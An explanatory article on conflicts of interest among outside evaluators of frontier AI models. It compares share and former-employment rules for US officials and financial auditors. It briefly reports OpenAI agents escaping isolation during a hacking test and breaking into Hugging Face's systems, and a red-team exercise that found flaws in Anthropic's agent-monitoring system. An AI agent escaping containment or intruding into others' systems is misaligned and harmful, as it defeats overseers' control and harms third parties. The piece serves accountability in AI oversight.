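# Shares in AI developers and former jobs there: conflicts of interest among outside evaluators of AI models

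## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and which personal ties are in dispute

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. These developers test their own models and also let outsiders test them. The outside evaluators may work for a nonprofit, a government or a commercial firm. Many of the people able to do the work hold shares in a developer, used to work for one, or advise one. A public argument over whether such ties should disqualify evaluators began in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

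In an ordinary evaluation, the outside evaluator gives a model questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, in hacking or biology for example. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the results are used in repeated rounds of testing and fixing before the developer decides on a release, and they often appear in the "system card", the report that accompanies a new model. The work is often rushed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, but according to the voluntary standard SecureBio reports against, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

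Evaluators mostly do this kind of testing through an external interface, so they see the model's answers and little of the company around it. But developers now use their best models internally to write code and do research, and external interfaces don't show whether the controls on that use work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while sitting in its offices. Two such assessments had taken place by the time of the September promises.

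### Two assessments from the inside

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming (playing the attacker against) part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. According to METR's *Updates*, the exercise turned up several novel vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues report that METR thought some of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. That is a good argument for giving evaluators inside access, but it also means the findings depended heavily on what one person thought worth trying.

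The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during an internal test of hacking skill and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, to analyse what had happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, did the analysis.

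*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the evaluators' work at OpenAI. On 29 July the evaluators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had asked for one of the questions, and it also set the dates under investigation. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and repair plans. The visit was planned for two days but grew to six, spread over July and August, because OpenAI twice invited the evaluators back to fill gaps they had pointed out in their drafts. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, leaving much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. They could not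 query the main model involved, and they had to request data instead of pulling it from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms, though the evaluators could state at the top whether the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions.

METR and Redwood took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimated that they used roughly $400,000 in credits. In a footnote to the report that is franker than most disclosures, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, that they knew their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that these considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The pressure they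 describe comes from METR's position as an organisation, not from anyone's shares or former job. Still, the footnote suggests how a personal tie could bias a report. Without falsifying anything, an evaluator could shift the emphasis, soften the wording or drop a point, and an outside reader would have almost no way to check those choices.

### The evaluators, and the promises of September 2026

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in 2023. It is funded by donations. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use large amounts of free computing access from developers. Apollo Research examines whether a model might covertly work against its developer's intentions. It takes a different position on funding, arguing in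 *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation for their work. Transluce, another nonprofit, is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend.

Governments also run evaluation institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute both works with METR and helps fund it, so public and private evaluators are not fully separate. Commercial evaluators include Vals AI, which has about 30 employees and builds tests for industry-specific tasks, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty has an agreement with Anthropic that raises its own conflict-of-interest questions. The whole field consists of a few dozen organisations.

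Until late summer 2026, these groups worked in what CNBC (2026) called a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development and committed his company to hosting an external team with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. At the end of the month, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". No federal regulator backed these commitments. A few small organisations would supply much of what the public learned about safety inside the developers, and people began to ask who worked for these organisations.

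El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reported that METR's people include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, had publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors around Anthropic. Within days of Amodei's essay, a post on X alleged that money tied to Anthropic shares was reaching METR through foundations. Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that the post had nearly five million views, but had not checked whether the allegation was true.

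On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that experts worried about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* summarises Anthropic's four requirements for such evaluators as specialist expertise, deep access, freedom to publish, and real independence, which means no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. These requirements cover shares but not past employment.

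OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that will analyse models while they are still in training. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are fixed times that must pass between working for one side and working for the other. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the arrangement falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but denied that they have the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

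### Shares, past jobs and advice

Three kinds of personal tie are at issue, and a single person can easily have all of them.

Shares are the most concrete of the disputed ties. A person has a direct financial interest in a developer if they hold its shares, options or similar rights themselves. The interest is indirect if they hold it through, for example, an index fund or a company that owns part of the developer. Evaluators' direct interests mostly come from former jobs, because technology companies often pay employees partly in shares or options.

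A young company usually pays its staff partly in shares, or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. This saves the company cash, and employees gain if the company does well. The shares vest, meaning that the employee earns them in instalments by staying. If a company grants an engineer 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years, and she leaves after three, she keeps 3,000 and forfeits the rest. These vested shares are part of her pay for work already done, and she can normally keep them for as long as she likes.

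A former employee may also own shares for longer than she likes. If the company is listed, as Meta is, she can sell on any trading day. Shares in a private company trade on no exchange, and the main chance to sell them is a tender offer, a sale held when the company chooses, in which holders may sell some of their shares. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and later founded METR, says she sold all her OpenAI equity to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work, and would have sold earlier if there had been more opportunities. OpenAI did not let her donate the equity, put it into a charitable fund or give it to another employee. Instead, in September 2021, she signed a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of whatever it turned out to be worth. This is one person's experience of one company's terms, which may have changed since, but it shows that a former employee can keep holding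 shares without having decided to. If a rule required her to sell before evaluating any model, she might be unable to comply at the time.

A conflict of interest from a former job is harder to measure than one from shares. Evaluators want to hire people who have built AI systems at a developer because they know how such systems fail. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants as well as AI, told NPR that evaluators need real expertise and so have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Barnes notes that confidentiality agreements also bar former employees from criticism based on what they observed internally, however long ago they left.

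Advice is the tie people notice least, perhaps because it looks like part of the same public-spirited work. An adviser may charge a developer for consulting or may help for free. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR has continued to help AI companies write their frontier safety policies, which set out which dangerous capabilities would require which safeguards. METR takes no money from these companies, so its advice is unpaid. This removes one reason to go easy on the developer, but an adviser still has an interest in the advice having been good.

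### Four ways a tie could bend a judgement

These ties could bias an evaluator's judgement in quite different ways, but none of them is a bias in itself.

Money gives an evaluator a self-interest in the result. Picture someone who holds a large block of a developer's shares and finds a flaw serious enough to delay a release, a few weeks before the next tender offer. Reporting it could cost her a good part of her savings. (A person with shares in a rival developer would have the opposite incentive, which nobody should find more comforting.)

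Familiarity can compromise an evaluator's independence through friendship and habits of thought, even without a financial interest. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. An evaluator with such ties may accept a friend's explanation when an evaluator without them would ask for the logs. Someone who spent years at a developer may also see a gap in its monitoring as an ordinary compromise because everybody there did. Embedded work can create familiarity where none existed. Charnock and colleagues warn that long-term proximity puts independence at risk, and suggest that colleagues who are not embedded should periodically review the findings.

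Self-review means judging one's own past work. A METR researcher who helped a developer decide which test results should trigger extra safeguards would face this conflict if asked two years later whether those triggers are adequate, because criticizing the developer would also mean criticizing their own work. The conflict is more direct for an engineer who built part of a monitoring system and then returns as an outsider to attack it.

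The last route is the hope of a future job. A junior evaluator who wants to join a developer's safety team knows that the people reading her draft may later decide whether to hire her. Cooling-off periods are meant for this case. Charnock and colleagues point out that nuclear regulation, bank supervision and auditing already use such rules to keep inspectors from softening their findings in hope of a later job.

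The distinction matters because a remedy for one of these ties does little for the others. Selling her shares ends the former engineer's financial interest in the price, but it doesn't change her friendships, her habits or her connection to the code she wrote. Time probably weakens a friendship, but it doesn't end the financial interest of someone who still holds shares. The hope of a future job can influence a person who has never owned a share or worked for a developer, so a form that asks only about past and present ties will miss it.

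People who accept all this still disagree about what to do. Some think that anyone who owns shares in a developer, or recently worked there, should not evaluate that developer at all. Others would let such people work as evaluators if they disclose their ties, do not serve as lead evaluator (the person who answers for an evaluation's scope and conclusions), and accept recusal from particular evaluations while working on others. Some also think that individual evaluators' personal ties matter less than who picks and pays the evaluating organisation.

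## The case for excluding people with shares in, or recent jobs at, a developer

The proposal with real support is that people should not evaluate a developer while they hold its shares or for a fixed period after working there. Hardly anyone proposes a lifetime ban on evaluators who once worked in the industry. Anthropic's requirements for its evaluators already include the rule on shares.

### What an outsider can check

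The argument starts from how little a reader can verify. If evaluators publish a set of test questions and a score, another group can put the same questions to the model. Embedded assessments produce much less that outsiders can check in this way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all the information relevant to its safety work, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see it instead, and pass on evidence and reasoned conclusions. Readers don't get the full logs, and may never learn which leads the evaluators dropped. They can find out who the evaluators are, what they own and where they used to work, so they have to rely on the evaluators' visible independence instead of checking the work themselves.

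Shares in a developer make an evaluation harder to trust even when their owner is scrupulous. Readers who learn that an evaluator owns $500,000 of the developer's shares can't correct for it, because they don't know which passages she influenced or in which direction. She may have been too harsh because she was trying not to favor the developer.

A fixed rule is also easy to enforce, because documents can show whether someone owns shares in a company. Deciding whether a holding is too small to matter, or a role too minor, takes judgement, and the people most likely to make that judgement are the evaluator's own managers, who want her on the project. No regulator oversees this field, so outsiders would have to trust the managers' judgement.

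The discovery of an evaluator's tie to a developer can do far more damage than the tie itself. Suppose ten people contribute equally to a report and one of them owns shares in the developer. Leaving her out loses a tenth of the work. If the discovery of her shares would lead readers to dismiss the whole report, keeping her makes sense only if the chance of discovery is below one in ten. The developer can exploit the discovery as easily as its critics can, if it wants to discredit the report's findings. This arithmetic is crude, and the argument for exclusion is weaker when few other experts could do the work. One METR staff member carried out the whole red-teaming exercise at Anthropic in March 2026. If nobody else could have done it, excluding that person would have meant no findings at all.

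Some critics apply the same reasoning to whole organisations. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, argues that an independent evaluation organisation needs a different culture from the developers'. Otherwise it may look for the same failures and miss the same ones. Its staff should also have separate social circles and career prospects, so that friendships and hopes of a job don't put pressure on them. The author accepts that a couple of senior people from industry can be a good thing, but objects to a field in which such people are everywhere.

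Joe Bak-Coleman, a scientist who studies collective behaviour, comes close to arguing for exclusion. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum are closely tied to the industry through donors and through staff who move between the two. The Forum wrote AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio reports against. Its checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. He points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that someone who resigned last month, finished a consulting contract last week or has a job offer can truthfully answer no.

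AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest", but it does not ask for individuals to be excluded because of their personal conflicts. Its firm prohibitions apply to evaluator organisations, which developers should not own or govern, do other significant business with, or pay according to what they find.

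### The dispute over METR and Anthropic

When Amodei promised in September 2026 to host outside evaluators, he named METR as an example of a suitable team. Within days, critics pointed to METR's links to Anthropic. In a hostile New York Post article on 15 September, *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, Thomas Barrabi (2026) traced METR's origins to leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. He added that Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of the movement until his conviction for fraud, had been one of Anthropic's biggest early investors. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) described the professional ties more calmly. Barnes had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI employee, ran the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

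Kevin Bass, who wrote the widely read post on X, made the financial allegation. It concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic. According to Protos, Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated it at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth more than $7 billion. Bass claimed that this wealth helps to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that they support METR. If so, METR's donors would gain when Anthropic does well.

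Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all the shares and that he didn't personally benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. The latest tax filing from Good Ventures doesn't settle the matter, because it groups private investments into general categories and doesn't list Anthropic.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a more careful version of the charge. He thinks METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but points to $10 million that METR received from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits he can't prove it. He also notes that Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic. But his main complaint is about METR's staff.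 He argues that if they had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its "highest priority", and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. According to NPR, its recently adopted conflict-of-interest policy balances "required skills and potential bias". METR has therefore rejected a fixed bar, since a skilled person with a conflict can still take part. As for Bass's allegation, METR's ban on donations from developers' employees would not stop money from Moskovitz's foundations, because he is an investor in Anthropic, not an employee.

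A rule against personal shareholdings would not affect the money Bass describes, even if he is right about it, because that money goes to METR, not to individual evaluators. A rule on recent jobs and job offers would have affected actual evaluations. Bak-Coleman names Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR in 2025. In May 2026 METR published a risk report that covered OpenAI and credited Cunningham for work on evaluations and infrastructure. His former job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. At Transluce, Luke Hewitt co-wrote an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o after consulting for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributing to that model's system card.

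The most awkward case is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded that nobody on the team was simultaneously employed there. Bak-Coleman takes this from METR's own disclosures. The assessment was not flattering to the company. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls for the industry to slow down. That is some evidence against a soft report, but a team without the job talks might still have written a harsher one.

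### How US law treats its own officials

The US government has applied a similar bar to its own staff since the 1960s. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute, an executive branch employee may not take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" if she knows it would affect her own finances. A particular matter, such as a contract, an investigation or the evaluation of one company's model, concerns specific parties or a small identifiable group. Giving advice or a recommendation counts as taking part, even if a colleague makes the final decision.

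The interests that the statute treats as her own include those of her spouse and minor children, any organisation where she is a director or employee, and any company with which she is negotiating for a job. A federal employee in the position of METR's evaluator in November would therefore have had to stay out of the Anthropic assessment. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful violation. Prosecutors don't have to show that the interest changed her decision, and supporters of exclusion want a rule that works the same way.

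A federal rule, 5 CFR 2640.202, exempts small holdings. An official may work on a matter that involves a company as a party if she, her spouse and her minor children together own no more than $15,000 of its securities. For a matter that affects a whole industry, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them combined. The exemption covers only publicly traded securities, so an official with $10,000 of Meta shares could help the government evaluate a Meta model, but one with $10,000 of shares in a private developer could not help evaluate that developer's model.

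An official can also ask for a waiver. She must fully disclose the interest, and before she takes part, the person who appointed her must decide in writing that it is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. For members of federal advisory committees, the appointing official may instead find that the need for their services outweighs the conflict. Congress thus made an explicit concession to scarce expertise for part-time advisers, but not for regular staff.

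The rules on former jobs are milder. Under 5 CFR 2635.502, an official has a "covered relationship" with anyone she worked for in the past year, as an employee, consultant or contractor. If that employer is a party to a matter, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, she should stay out of it unless her agency authorises her to take part. The agency may do so if the government's interest in her taking part outweighs the doubt about her impartiality. It can consider how sensitive the matter is and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else.

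A longer bar of two years applies under 5 CFR 2635.503, which is aimed at farewell gifts to future officials. It applies only if the former employer made an "extraordinary payment", meaning one that was worth more than $10,000, fell outside the employer's established pay and benefits programme, and was decided on after the employer learned that the person might join the government.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors in the United States, goes further on shares. It publishes a list of companies, including reactor operators and manufacturers, whose securities many of its staff may not own, whatever they are working on. The ban also covers their spouses and minor children. A person who moves into a covered post normally has 90 days to sell. A similar list for AI could be short, covering the few frontier developers and parent companies such as Google's owner Alphabet,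 but it would have to include private companies to be effective.

### A researcher six months out

A researcher might leave a private developer with vested shares worth $300,000 and, six months later, join the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government institute that tests frontier models. Her old employer's newest model might be next in the queue.

Section 208 bars her from that evaluation from her first day. It doesn't make her sell, and she can work on other developers' models, though her ethics office would need to consider whether a rival's result could directly affect the value of her shares. The small-holdings exemption doesn't apply because the company is private. An official could grant a waiver, but would struggle to call $300,000 insubstantial unless she was very rich. If her absence from such work would seriously impair her ability to do her job, the institute can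 order her to sell. She can then apply for a certificate of divestiture, which lets her put off the capital gains tax if she reinvests in permitted assets such as diversified funds. If the developer isn't holding a tender offer, she may be unable to sell, in which case she stays off the evaluation.

Suppose she does sell the shares in her first week. Section 208 no longer applies to them, but the one-year rule on former employers applies for another six months, because the year began when she left the developer. During that time, she should not evaluate her old employer's model without authorisation. She could still help write a testing standard for all developers, since the one-year rule covers only matters with specific parties.

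The two-year rule probably doesn't affect her, because she earned her shares under the company's ordinary pay plan. It would if the developer had let her keep unvested shares that departing staff normally forfeit after learning of her government job. If she had received $50,000 of those shares on the day she left, she would have to stay out of evaluations of her old employer's models for another 18 months, unless the head of her agency granted a waiver.

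If the institute had a list like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, she would have to sell her shares even if her work at the institute never involved her old employer's models, and her husband would have to sell any he owned. The list would not restrict her for having worked at the developer.

The rules at the UK's AI Security Institute rely more on discretion and less on numerical limits. The institute is part of a government department, and the Civil Service Management Code requires civil servants to declare any shares whose value they could increase through their official position. They must then follow the department's instructions on whether to keep, sell or otherwise manage the shares.

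The rules for officials are thus strict about shares and fairly relaxed about former jobs, and they bar people from particular matters rather than from the profession. They also depend on disclosure and enforcement systems that outside evaluators lack. Many officials file financial disclosure reports, agencies have ethics staff to read them, and prosecutors can act on a violation. None of this covers a METR employee working inside Anthropic. A nonprofit could easily adopt the same prohibition, but outsiders would still have to trust it to check its own staff.

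### Appointments at the government institutes

The best-known dispute over an appointment at the US institute concerned Paul Christiano. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, from anonymous sources, that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and apparently did not object to his old job or any shares. According to the introduction to his published lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so the one-year rule would have stopped applying to him well before he was appointed the institute's head of safety in 2024.

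He left that post in 2026 but still advises the institute. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns part of it, and on the committee that governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. If his advisory role makes him a government employee, even a part-time one, section 208 treats the foundation's financial interest in OpenAI as his own. He would then need a waiver to take part in the institute's work on OpenAI's models, even if he owned no OpenAI shares himself.

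The UK institute seems to have had no comparable public fight over a single appointment, and criticism has focused on the pattern of appointments. In the essay, the ControlAI adviser points out that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and that Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The adviser does not allege that any of them softened a finding. A bar limited to recent jobs would stop applying to such people after a year or two, but much of what worries the adviser, such as shared culture and friends, could last much longer.

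### Is an appearance of bias enough?

One reader of that essay objected to this way of arguing. He wrote that expertise is rare, and that financial regulators also hire from the firms they oversee because they need people who understand finance. He preferred criticising an evaluator's specific decisions to "pointing at associations between people and inferring harmful behavior without evidence". The objection is reasonable, since having worked at OpenAI is not misconduct and a former employee may know about problems the company has kept hidden.

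Supporters of exclusion first reply that the objector is asking for evidence an outsider can't get. If bias leads an evaluator to leave out a question or soften a paragraph, there may be no specific decision for anyone to criticise. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that either holding shares in an assessed company or later taking a job there can "erode critical scrutiny even when outright fraud never materializes". They cite research on financial auditing, and how well it applies to AI evaluators is a separate question.

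Another reply is that excluding people does not imply they are dishonest. A judge who steps aside from a case involving her own bank is not admitting to corruption, and section 208 applies to honest and dishonest officials alike. The ControlAI adviser also says that the concern is structural and not about whether any particular person is independent. A general rule may be kinder to the people it excludes, because nobody has to decide in public whether any of them can be trusted.

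These replies are most convincing for embedded assessments, which readers are least able to check. They are weaker for a test that another group can repeat, since a biased score would eventually conflict with another group's result. They also make a stronger case for excluding current shareholders than former employees, because they don't establish how long a former job should count. The US government counts it for one year. Bak-Coleman cites the scientific journal PNAS, which treats a competing interest as relevant for 48 months before an author submits a paper.

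However, the PNAS period governs what authors must disclose and doesn't stop them from publishing. Bak-Coleman's other model is the procedures of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with ties to a competing drug or device maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Both sets of rules are stricter than AEF-1's question about current employment, but they still let a person with a conflict take part in much of the work.

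## What financial auditors may own, and when they may change sides

Critics of today's AI evaluators often cite financial auditors as the model, and Gyges doubted that METR's staff would meet the auditors' standard. The comparison makes sense because auditors also read confidential records and publish opinions that outsiders can't fully check. Audit rules are very strict about shares, but they are more lenient about former jobs than these critics suggest.

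The main American text is *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) usually called Rule 2-01. The SEC regulates the US securities markets, and public companies must give it accounts that an independent auditor has checked. An auditor fails the rule's general test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor can't judge impartially. The rule also lists particular ties that disqualify an auditor automatically.

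When it adopted the core of the present rule, the SEC (2000) explained that it relies on visible facts because objectivity is a state of mind, which usually can't be proved directly. It looks at whether a tie gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest, has the auditor check his own work, or has him act as the client's manager, employee or advocate. Friendship isn't on that list, but the SEC encourages auditors to step aside when a personal relationship might matter, even if no rule requires it. It cites a lawsuit in which a federal court criticised an Ernst & Young partner's "seeming spinelessness" and blamed it partly on his close relationship with the client's chief executive, who had once been a fellow partner at the firm.

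Suppose the rules applied to a safety researcher who left a private AI developer on 31 March 2026 with vested shares. In September she joined an outside evaluation organisation, which begins an embedded assessment of her old employer in November.

### Shares and other investments

Any direct financial interest in a client, however small, disqualifies an auditor. *Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues, 2000) describes a partner who led the audit of a company in which his wife had held a $250 interest through a neighbourhood investment club. He hadn't known about it, but the firm still had to inform the SEC and the client. The rules for US officials, by contrast, exempt small holdings in listed companies.

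Indirect interests disqualify an auditor only if they are material (large enough to matter). In 1999 accountants generally treated a holding below 5% of a person's net worth as immaterial. Rule 2-01 now makes an exception for diversified funds, as long as the auditor owns no more than 5% of the fund. Suppose the researcher sold her shares for $300,000 and put the money into an index fund that had 4% of its assets in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. She would indirectly have $12,000 invested in Alphabet, and the share rule would still let her evaluate DeepMind.

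The ban also covers some shares that an auditor holds indirectly. If she controls an investment vehicle or takes part in its investment decisions, its shares in the client count as her own. The same is true if she invests in an undiversified vehicle that has 20% or more of its investments in the client. Shares in a company that has invested in the client can also disqualify her, but only if that company's stake in the client is material to the company and gives it significant influence over the client. If the same rule applied to AI evaluators, someone would have to decide whether Amazon has significant influence over Anthropic before an Amazon shareholder could evaluate Anthropic's models.

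The investments of a spouse, a partner who lives as a spouse, or a dependent count as the auditor's own. If the researcher's husband still worked at the developer and received shares as pay, selling her own shares would not be enough.

She would have to sell before joining the November assessment, even though she had earned the shares as pay and the developer had held no tender offer. Rule 2-01 gives people 30 days to dispose of an unsolicited gift or inheritance, counted from when they know about it and have the right to sell, but it makes no such allowance for an auditor's own shares from an old job. A blind trust wouldn't help, since the rules already excluded that in 1999. Pledging to donate most of the value later, as Barnes did, wouldn't help either, because she would still own the shares until then.

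If the researcher took part anyway, the whole organisation would lose its independence for that assessment. Audit firms have a narrow exception if the person didn't know about the problem, the firm corrects it promptly, and the firm has proper controls. Otherwise the audited company may need a different firm to redo the audit.

### Who is a covered person

The share ban applies to the audit firm and its covered persons. These include the audit team, which is made up of the people who work on the audit and anyone who advises them on a technical or industry-specific question during it.

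Covered persons also include those who supervise the audit, up to the firm's chief executive, and those who check its quality, assess the lead partner's performance or recommend their pay. A partner or manager elsewhere in the firm is covered if they provide the client with ten or more hours of other services, such as tax advice. Every partner in the office where the lead partner mainly works on the audit is covered too.

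Under these rules, the researcher could keep her shares and evaluate other developers, as long as she stayed away from the November assessment. That might be hard, because she knows how her old employer's monitoring system works and her colleagues have an obvious reason to ask her about it. Answering could make her part of the team, and her shares would then disqualify the organisation. To follow the rule, the organisation would have to do without her advice on the subject she knows best.

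The ban doesn't cover everyone, but that would also be of little help to a small evaluator. Most partners at a large accounting firm have nothing to do with any given client, and many work in other offices. An evaluation organisation may have one office and a handful of senior people. If those people are treated as partners, none of them could own shares in any developer the organisation evaluates.

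The rule's list of banned investments also doesn't include shares in a client's competitors. This gap matters more in AI than in most industries, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a damaging report on one could be worth a lot to shareholders of another. It may be tolerable for an auditor of one supermarket chain to own a few shares in another.

### What went wrong at PricewaterhouseCoopers

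Until the new rule took effect in 2001, the ban covered every partner in an audit firm, whatever they worked on. It also covered other professionals who worked for the client and managers in offices that did a significant part of the audit, along with their spouses, cohabitants and dependents.

PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the five largest accounting firms, repeatedly broke these rules. In January 1999 the SEC (1999) censured it over more than 70 instances in which partners, managers or the firm's pension fund had bought securities of audit clients. The firm's leaders told their partners that the violations in the Tampa office were "aberrant". The settlement required the firm to investigate itself under the supervision of an outside lawyer, Jess Fardella.

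PwC asked its professionals to report any violations since their last annual declaration, and warned them that a false answer could be a crime. According to Fardella and colleagues, about 1,885 of the 36,170 people in the final count reported a total of 8,064 violations. Almost half the partners, 1,301 out of 2,698, reported at least one. All twelve regional partners who helped run the firm's independence programme had violations, and one had 38.

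The investigators also picked 200 partners at random and had auditors go through their tax returns and brokerage statements. About 77.5% of the partners had at least one violation they hadn't reported. The rate for other staff was 8.5%, and all of those were managers.

The famous figure of 8,064 violations is easy to misread. CNNfn's *SEC hits Pricewaterhouse* (2000) reported that PwC had "widely violated" the ban on owning shares in clients, which is true, although more than half of the reported violations involved mutual funds. The investigators counted each fund separately, and the same investment again for each family member who held it. One audit partner had 35 violations from a single holding because he was a reviewing partner for 35 related funds. About 46% of the violations arose only because PwC had been formed by a merger in 1998, which barred each old firm's partners from investing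 in the other's clients.

Few of the people involved had done work for the client in question. About 60 had worked on an audit of a client that filed accounts with the SEC, or of such a client's affiliate, while they or their families had a prohibited interest. Their violations made up about 2% of the total. The investigators didn't study whether these ties had affected the audits, and they came across no sign of an effect.

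People attributed 3,545 of the violations to failing to check the list of prohibited companies, 1,561 to not understanding the rules, and 671 to not knowing what their spouses were investing in. The investigators concluded that excusable mistakes, laxity and indifference to the rules explained most of the violations, though at least one person admitted breaking the rules on purpose.

AI evaluators currently rely on staff to declare their own interests. That did not work well at PwC, where most of the sampled partners failed to report everything, even though the firm had lists of prohibited companies, annual declarations and partners assigned to enforce the rules. An evaluator has far fewer developers to keep track of, so honest mistakes should be rarer, but declarations are still weak evidence if nobody compares them with financial records.

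### Why the SEC narrowed its ban

The SEC decided that the share ban should focus on people who could influence an audit. Nearly half of American households by then owned shares, more couples had two careers, and people changed jobs more often. A ban on every partner's investments therefore restricted many families who had nothing to do with the client. According to the Journal of Accountancy (2000), the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, also wanted the rules to reflect that partners' spouses increasingly made their own investments.

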